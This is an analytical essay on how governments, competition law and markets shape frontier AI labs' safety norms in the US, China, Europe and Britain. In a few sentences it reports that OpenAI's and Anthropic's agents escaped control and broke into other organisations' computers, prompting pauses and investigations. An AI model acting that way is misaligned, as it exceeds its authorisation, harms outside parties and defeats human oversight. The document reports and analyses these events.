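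Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, cites as a precedent a cartel of German carmakers that the European Commission ruled against in 2021. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Their agreement, like a pacing agreement between AI labs, limited how fast a technology improved. But the carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas the labs would slow the dangerous technology itself so that safeguards could catch up. A court would still have to decide whether that was the labs' real purpose.

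Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He feared that new rules would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

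Lehane and Amodei may have had different things in mind. Existing law probably allows labs to discuss how an agent escaped or how to prevent another escape. It is much less likely to let them agree not to train a more capable model before spring. By October the request had grown, and Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. His statement suggests that the discussions Lehane described are legal, but it leaves largely open whether labs may agree on a common speed.

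The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. A lab could also ask the department whether it would sue over a proposed agreement. A favourable answer would help but would not prevent customers or state prosecutors from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow down counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

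Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with one another. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it also binds labs that refuse to cooperate. Federal reluctance to regulate is therefore a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than the Sherman Act. The government has declined to set a pace, and its competition officials have discouraged the labs from seeking permission to set one together.

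### Independent norms or self-interest

The pauses were less defiant of the government than Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Trump did not want the country to slow down, but he never ordered a lab to continue a training run or release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also had legal reasons to stop. Their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the former FTC chair Lina Khan pointed out that existing law makes no exception for AI. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating both companies, among others.

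OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, was probably the most expensive, because its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Based on the market account, we would expect OpenAI to hurry. But businesses might not want a model that goes beyond its instructions, so ordinary quality control could have led to the same decision.

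The timing of Amodei's call to slow down is as consistent with a sincere policy as with a selfish one. Some critics think the call serves his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made it. A slowdown usually suits whoever is ahead, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. But the timing also fits Anthropic's published policy, which commits it to delaying a dangerous model on its own if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also asked the government for guidance on safety cooperation under competition law in 2024, well before it prepared to list its shares.

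OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain as a leader protecting its position, since Karpf says it was losing to Anthropic. The pauses also stopped OpenAI's own work, whereas the essay mostly called for action by others. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to follow a norm of stopping some work, at least briefly, after their systems escape control. Their support for a slower pace in general is still only a stated norm, because neither has committed to slowing down while its rivals carry on.

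A long pause by a lab that was behind its rivals and had not had an incident would be better evidence of that wider norm. Meta's delay may come closest, because the company trails OpenAI and Anthropic. But Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present it as proof that a lab can restrain itself.

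## China: labs under a directing state

China is where the state-led account is most likely to hold. The government vets public chatbots, has a stake in DeepSeek through a state fund, and decides which leading AI researchers may travel abroad. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have refused a military use of its models, let alone sued over one as Anthropic did. Yet Chinese labs differ in what they publish about risk and how they release their models, and officials have more than once softened a rule before it took effect.

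### The posture and its claimed roots

China's drive for technological self-reliance is much older than its rivalry with the United States over AI. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, trace it to a 1956 science plan that followed Mao's principle that China should rely on its own efforts. The plan set 57 major tasks, mostly in defence and basic industry. Liu and Tan divide policy since 1949 into a military-industrial phase until 1978, a market phase until 2012 and a security-first phase since then. They find that national leaders shaped policy in all three phases and companies had relatively little say.

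Liu and Tan attribute this record to culture. They argue that a tradition of rule by "sage-kings" leads the Chinese public to see technology as a path to an ideal society and to accept strong state leadership of it. In their view, "inward-looking self-actualization" drives China's AI programme more than a desire for global dominance.

The plans are well documented, but the cultural explanation is hard to test. The Soviet Union withdrew its technical help in 1960, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A government without a sage-king tradition might have reacted to such pressure the same way. The market phase is also hard to explain by culture, because a tradition that old should have been just as strong in those decades. Liu and Tan cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who instead argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter in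 order to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central, to replace today's warfare of sensors, networks and precision weapons. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, studied Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024. The Chinese authors generally expected more unmanned weapons, AI support for commanders and looser units that mix people with machines. They also expected each side to try to think faster than the other and disrupt the other's thinking, even in peacetime. One pair of authors expected drone swarms that act increasingly without human control to arrive around the 2050s.

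Russian theorists argue about what kind of war is coming, whereas China's Party and army leadership define an official "form of warfare" that guides military planning. This is fairly close to the evidence of culture that Johnston asked for, since the ideas are recorded separately from what the army does. But the Chinese authors treat the United States as the front-runner and study its projects closely, so they may be copying a rival more than expressing a tradition. Their writings reveal little about what the state expects of a commercial lab. China has published no strategy for military AI, and its 2017 national AI plan mentions defence without describing applications.

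Officials routinely pair development with security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, reports that an article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 provides for support for AI research and computing and for better risk monitoring. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and warned about AI's advance in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Labs cannot tell from this pairing which aim should give way when the two conflict. In May 2026 a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it.

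### How the state reaches a lab

The most direct control is over what models say. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provincial office reviews the filing first and the national office afterwards. A technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination, and set pass marks for the company's tests:

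- Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable.
- They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The Chinese state requires labs to train refusals into their models, so a Chinese chatbot's trained behaviour, at least on political content, is poor evidence of what its developers believe. In the United States, by contrast, the appeals court in Washington treated Claude's trained refusals as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

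Companies still seem to have some influence over these rules. Officials drafted a requirement that all training data reflect "core socialist values" but never brought it into force. It would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions also softened several requirements, though they strengthened protection for children. Either change could reflect lobbying or the government's own wish for a strong AI industry.

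The regulator also investigates labs. In September 2026 it was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Party organisations within companies are a less visible channel of influence. The Communist Party's constitution calls for one in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate the organisation's activities. In state enterprises, these organisations take part in major decisions. Little is known about their role in private AI labs, and there is no well-documented case of one deciding what a lab released or refused.

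State investment is better documented. The data firm PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year involving state-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). In June 2026 DeepSeek raised over $7.4 billion in its first round of outside funding. About $150 million came from a government-backed AI fund, which had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

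CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. At a valuation of more than $50 billion, the fund's $150 million bought about 0.3% of the company, while the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of roughly 84%. The state cannot outvote him, though as a shareholder it may learn things that other officials do not. The state's formal influence may have grown since then, because in October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from what The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* calls some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

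The government also restricts foreign travel by AI staff. A Bloomberg report from May 2026, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, said that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad. Officials had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, but rarely staff of private companies. They choose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that by late September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short holidays. Exit rules in force since 15 September explicitly allow officials to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

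The clearest case of control over foreign sales is Manus, a company that developed AI agents in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, but Beijing demanded that the sale be undone, even though the company had moved abroad. The authorities reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to extend export controls to AI itself. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a lab would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three conditions:

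- The lab used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

The first threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order. The ministry said it had considered international practice, so an American rule may have influenced Chinese policy after the American government had dropped it. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four exceeded the second threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

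It is unclear how much the new controls will restrict labs. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and said it would not restrict access through apps and online services. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, even though the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received clearance to release models abroad, according to a state media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will be little more than paperwork or a new means of control. It could easily be both, because the ministry can approve every release now and still delay one later.

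The state's wishes and the labs' interests differ over chips. Nearly every AI researcher whom Lawfare contributors met in China complained of having too little computing power. Yet the government encourages companies to use Huawei's chips instead of American ones, and President Trump has claimed that Beijing mostly refuses to let them buy Nvidia's H200. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips after official encouragement, ran into technical trouble and returned to Nvidia for training, keeping Huawei's chips for running the model. DeepSeek has since helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve their products. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek followed the state's preference only where doing so didn't hinder its work.

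### Five labs under one government

The government treated open release as a priority from 2021, when its five-year plan encouraged institutions to publish their code. But it did not order labs to release their models openly, and some have not. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that ByteDance releases only some of its models openly. At Moonshot, technicians said the researchers favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue.

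Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. A lab that gives the weights away loses some of the income that would repay this, but it gains users and a reputation abroad, which a company behind the American leaders badly needs. The market account therefore explains much of the openness. It explains Liang's position less well. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and two years later he repeated his promise of open source to investors, some of whom were pressing DeepSeek to earn more.

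The labs differ more in what they publish about danger. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only company from mainland China to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework. METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published one included no Chinese companies.

| Lab | Own framework for severe risks | Examples of testing or caution | Release of weights | Public position |
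|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None known | Safety assessment of its R1 model, published eight months after release | Open | Liang promises general AI and open source |
| Alibaba | None known, but it took part in a national one | Filing tests for its chatbot | Mixed | Chief executive Eddie Wu aims for superintelligence |
| Zhipu | None known, despite the Seoul promise | Staged release of GLM-5.3 | Mostly open | Co-founder Tang Jie stresses safety evaluation |
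| Moonshot | None known | Curbs on cyber offence in Kimi | Kimi K3 is open | Staff divided over openness |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, with red lines | Publishes tests of other labs' models as well | Mostly open | Director Zhou Bowen wants safety to keep pace with capability |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported Zhipu's staged release in September 2026 and Moonshot's curbs in October. If these labs were only doing what the state required, their precautions would probably look more alike. Liang has also spoken of safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. None of this shows how strict any lab would be if caution meant losing a lead over its rivals.

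Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most detailed framework and is also the lab closest to the state. It is a public research institute founded with government support in 2020. It earns little from selling models, so it has less revenue to lose from a red line than Moonshot does. Its framework counts against the idea that only a lab independent of its government will set limits for itself, though one institute cannot show that state backing makes labs more careful.

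Beijing has so far let labs make most decisions about openness themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider open distribution an unacceptable risk. That may change as models improve. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that officials may sort open models into risk tiers, with different rules for each.

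### The safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises them as promises to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. The Carnegie Endowment found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments, including in some of the wording. For instance, both sets of signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats.

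The two texts differ on what happens when a test finds something alarming. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to define intolerable levels of risk in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Chinese text has no equivalent. A company that signed it could find in testing that a model helped people make weapons, release it anyway, and still have kept most of its promises. The difference may be smaller in practice, since in February 2026 Anthropic qualified its promise to pause, and Zhipu signed the Seoul text without publishing a framework.

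It is unclear whether the companies or the state led. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Seven months later, the companies signed a similar text at home, under an industry alliance run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The content came largely from abroad, but a state body issued the invitation. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the companies were imitating foreign labs in a form that their government had approved, and they probably felt some pressure to join.

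According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers, the companies restated the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation. It is disputed whether the companies have kept their commitments. A reader commenting on an AI Frontiers article objected that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that month how they were implementing the first set. The reader added that the supposed second round, which companies had not signed, was only the alliance's plan for future work. Even if the reader is right, the disclosures were self-reported.

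### Two frameworks with similar names

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider harm to society. Red lines mark outcomes the lab considers intolerable, and yellow lines serve as early warnings. A model below both lines is in a green zone and can go ahead with ordinary precautions. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one past a red line should not go ahead until its developers reduce the risk. The Seoul signatories promised a similar approach, which the Chinese commitments left out.

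The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It placed every model in the green or yellow zone, so the tests could not show whether the laboratory would hold back a model of its own that crossed a red line. An updated report in February 2026 examined five of the areas in more detail.

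The AI Safety Governance Framework comes instead from a national standards committee, TC260, under the internet regulator's direction. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, of September 2024, as a voluntary "toolbox". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that version 2.0, released a year later, kept the Party's concern with political content but also covered open-source models, jobs and the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Alibaba and Huawei took part in the work. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump.

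Neither framework is binding law, so the strictest enforceable duties on Chinese labs still concern content. But state bodies have begun to test for other dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to a safety benchmark that had mostly covered harmful content and adversarial attacks. In this way, a norm that began among foreign labs could become a Chinese requirement, much as American labs' policies helped shape California's law.

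*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading Chinese experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Because its members move between universities, state bodies and international meetings, professional influence on the labs is hard to separate from the state's own.

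### What military contracts show

The Chinese army publishes some of its tenders and contract awards. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET report, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many young private companies also won contracts. The notices leave out secret purchases, so they cannot show how much the army spends on AI or which supplier matters most.

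DeepSeek appears in army tenders more often than any other frontier lab. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from that year mentioned its models, and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm that all the products in the documents existed.

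A tender can name DeepSeek without the lab's involvement, because anyone can download the model and an army contractor can adapt it without telling the lab. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and would probably continue, but offered no public proof. The US government has made similar accusations against Zhipu, which it put on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and against Alibaba. Both companies rejected the accusations, but those denials don't commit them to refusing to help the military.

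The licence for DeepSeek's early models, including the first release of V3 in December 2024, forbade "military use in any way". A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that puts no limits on use. It presented the change as a way to let people build on its work freely, and there is no public sign that the army asked for it. But the lab had dropped its stated restriction just before Chinese military buyers began naming its models in tenders.

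The old clause might not have stopped them. When researchers linked to the Chinese army built on Llama, Meta objected that they had broken its terms. *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (The Diplomat, 2024) points out that Meta could never have enforced those terms against the Chinese military. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. DeepSeek does release its weights, so the Chinese military can use its models without asking, and the lab may never have faced the decision that Anthropic did.

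### Two readings of silence

Chinese labs may say nothing about military work because their leaders approve of it. Many of these leaders want China to be technologically independent, and DeepSeek has worked towards that goal at some disadvantage to itself. Engineers who believe America is trying to hold China back could see helping the Chinese army as an ordinary duty. The surveys of AI researchers include too few people working in China to measure how common that view is.

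They may also be silent because dissent is dangerous. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days officials halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and the following April they fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion. Other founders could see the risk without a written rule. A 2017 law obliges all Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese lab that sued, as Anthropic did, would have little chance of winning against the Party.

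A lab's silence about military use is weak evidence of whether it approves or objects. Suppose a lab that approved would always stay silent, and one that objected would stay silent 90% of the time. Silence would then multiply the odds that the lab approved by only 1.11 (1/0.9). A public refusal would be far more informative, but the penalties for objecting make one very unlikely.

Lab leaders' conduct on less sensitive matters is a better guide to their own preferences. In June, Liang reportedly accepted much less money from the state fund than it had planned to invest, and gave private investors no votes. Some labs keep their models closed although the president praises openness. These choices suggest that lab leaders have preferences of their own and act on them where the government leaves room, though those preferences may not concern war.

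Former employees could say more. Several researchers left DeepSeek before its first funding round, but they went to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, where they remain under the same government, and reports mention pay rather than principle as a reason. Someone who had moved abroad could speak more freely about what colleagues thought of military work. The travel rules make such a move less likely, and because they now cover spouses and children, anyone who does leave may have reason to stay quiet.

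## Europe and the United Kingdom

A lab in Europe may have to deal with several authorities that want different things, whereas in China one government has many ways to influence a lab. The European Union regulates general-purpose models, while France wants a national company that reduces its dependence on American suppliers. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but an American company owns it.

### Mistral and the AI Act

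Mistral was less than a year old when the EU settled the terms of its AI Act. In November 2023 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Also in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models instead of binding duties. The final deal in December kept binding duties but made them lighter for openly released models.

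This partly supports the lobbying account, since the French government asked for what Mistral wanted and got some of it. But France might have protected a promising company without being asked, and Germany had its own lab, Aleph Alpha, to consider. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model without making the weights public. A Dutch member of the European Parliament complained that the talk of European independence had been a front for American technology companies.

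In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act. The two positions are compatible, because the Act applies to a lab whether or not it signs. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing gives companies less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so if Mistral's models fall short of that level, signing that chapter placed very little burden on it.

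### Selling to armed forces

Mistral's defence work began to appear in public in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine labs by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists its main agreements:

- In February 2025 it joined the German defence company Helsing to develop models that help military equipment interpret its surroundings and communicate with operators.
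- In March it agreed to develop AI for mission planning with Singapore's defence ministry.
- In June it signed a contract with Luxembourg's defence minister.
- In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with it.
- In May it began a five-year partnership with Airbus that includes the aircraft maker's defence business.

The French armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral AI lasts three years and lets the forces run the company's models on their own premises or in a private cloud, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. It also covers public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. France created AMIAD in May 2024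 to master AI and avoid depending on other nations, according to Airbus (2025).

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accepts the principle that Anthropic resisted in Washington, that the government customer decides how to use the AI it buys. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence customers* (2026). He thought a defence ministry had far more legitimacy than its supplier to make such decisions, and that Mistral should decide only whom to work with. There is no public sign that the French government had to threaten the company to get this answer.

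Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". OpenAI's policy used the same two phrases until January 2024, so Mistral may have copied them. The ban covers only products on Mistral's own platform and exempts open models and anything run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. This exemption is how the French forces can use Mistral's models. An outsider who read only the list of prohibited content would take Mistral for one of the stricter labs. This resembles decoupling, except that Mistral states the exemption at the top of the policy.

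Helsing, Mistral's German partner, makes strike drones and military software rather than general-purpose models, and its founders set it up in 2021 to arm democracies. It restricts who may become a customer, rather than what customers may do, as Anthropic does. Such a rule is easier to enforce, because a company always knows whom it is selling to. But it gives no guidance when a democracy wants to use a weapon badly, and a company cannot recall drones from a customer that stops being democratic. The rule has also cost Helsing little business while European governments are rearming. Mistral seems less strict in choosing customers, since the American organisation Freedom House rates Singapore only "partly free".

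### Brussels, Paris or the market

Mistral came last of the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a failing grade. By June 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it had promised when it signed the Seoul commitments. It had also not published a detailed description of how its main model should behave. The grade partly reflects Mistral's failure to answer the institute's survey. It also reflects the judgement of reviewers who take catastrophic risk seriously. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, by contrast, told AFP that there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of a general AI running amok, because Mistral always deploys its systems where it can unplug them. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident two months later makes that reassurance less convincing.

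Mensch does care about safety in the narrower sense that a model does what its owner tells it to, which he says is fundamental to his clients. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open model that checks text and images for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) explains that developers write their own policy as a question and the model answers yes or no. The customer therefore decides what counts as harmful.

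Mistral's norms seem to depend more on its market than on either government. Its usage policy says technology should be "as neutral as possible", which suits a company that sells to banks, manufacturers and several armies. Mistral opposed the AI Act when the law threatened to be costly. It signed the code when that made compliance easier, but the EU does not appear to have obtained a safety framework from it so far.

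The French government's influence on Mistral is harder to separate from the market's, because the government is a customer and wants an independent supplier, which Mistral also wants to be. Defence brings in only 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company announced its agreements with Singapore and Luxembourg before the French one. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) also describes a French strategy of funding many promising ideas rather than a single project, which gives the state less reason to direct one company closely. A large foreign order that the French government disliked would be a better test of whether Mistral puts the government's wishes or the buyer's first.

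### How other labs answered the code

In the summer of 2025, every large lab that sells in Europe had to decide whether to sign the same EU code. The table combines the Commission's list of signatories with the Future of Life Institute's record of which labs had published a safety framework by June 2026.

| Lab | Home | Answer to the code | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | Signed | Published |
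| xAI | United States | Signed the safety chapter only | Published |
| Meta | United States | Refused | Published |
| Mistral | France | Signed | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu | China | No public position | None |

Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules, so it must show in some other way that it meets those duties. The five American labs responded in three different ways, although they share a government. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a text that their own government criticised. The state-led account can explain this only if the EU counts as one of the states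 that govern them.

Whether a lab signed the code is a poor guide to what it does. Meta refused to sign, yet in April 2026 it promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, which the code asks signatories to report. OpenAI signed the code, which requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. But the Future of Life Institute reports, based on OpenAI's survey response, that the company has no written requirement to notify any external body.

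The EU may have had more effect on which risks labs say they manage. Its code requires signatories to always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four, while its older scaling policy sets no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the code came out. However, California's law also influenced Anthropic's framework, and these examples show changes only in stated norms.

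### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, gain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is proportionally higher for small labs. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5% of it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

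The European Commission began with the mildest of its powers. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Labs now have to disclose information they could previously keep private, even if they never signed the GPAI Code of Practice. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories that it would concentrate on whether they kept to the code. Signing is therefore riskier for a company that has done little to follow it. If Mistral publishes a framework soon after an inquiry from the Commission, enforcement will be the most likely explanation.

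### Google DeepMind's condition of 2014

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the terms reportedly barred military or surveillance use of the London lab's technology. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2015 *Wired* article for this. The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how long the condition was supposed to last or who could enforce it.

The condition barely restricted Google's business at first, because Google sold little AI to armed forces. Google's 2018 principles then applied a similar limit to the whole company. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and the combined lab develops Gemini. The original condition would now cover Google's most important AI product, so it would restrict Google's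 business far more than it did in 2014.

When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the accompanying blog post. The classified Pentagon contract followed the next year. Hassabis may have changed his mind as the international situation worsened, or he may have defended a decision that he could no longer prevent. In either case, a norm that DeepMind had secured in a contract did not last after Google absorbed the company.

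The British government seems to have had no part in the condition, and no British law required Google to keep it. DeepMind's location matters more to its staff, whose union drive relies on British labour law.

### Access by agreement in Britain

Britain has no law that obliges a lab to submit a model for testing. Heijmans and colleagues describe its approach as laissez-faire and aligned with the United States, and report that the government shelved a bill to create a central AI authority. The government relied on voluntary cooperation instead. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. He launched the AI Safety Institute that November.

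*Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the labs had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain later signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In return, the institute could offer resources such as staff who had worked at leading labs and access to the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. It also built Inspect, a free platform that lets governments, companies and academics test what a model can do. This voluntary approach produced tests well over a year before the Commission could demand access to any model. But labs can withdraw, so the institute has reason to avoid offending the companies it examines.

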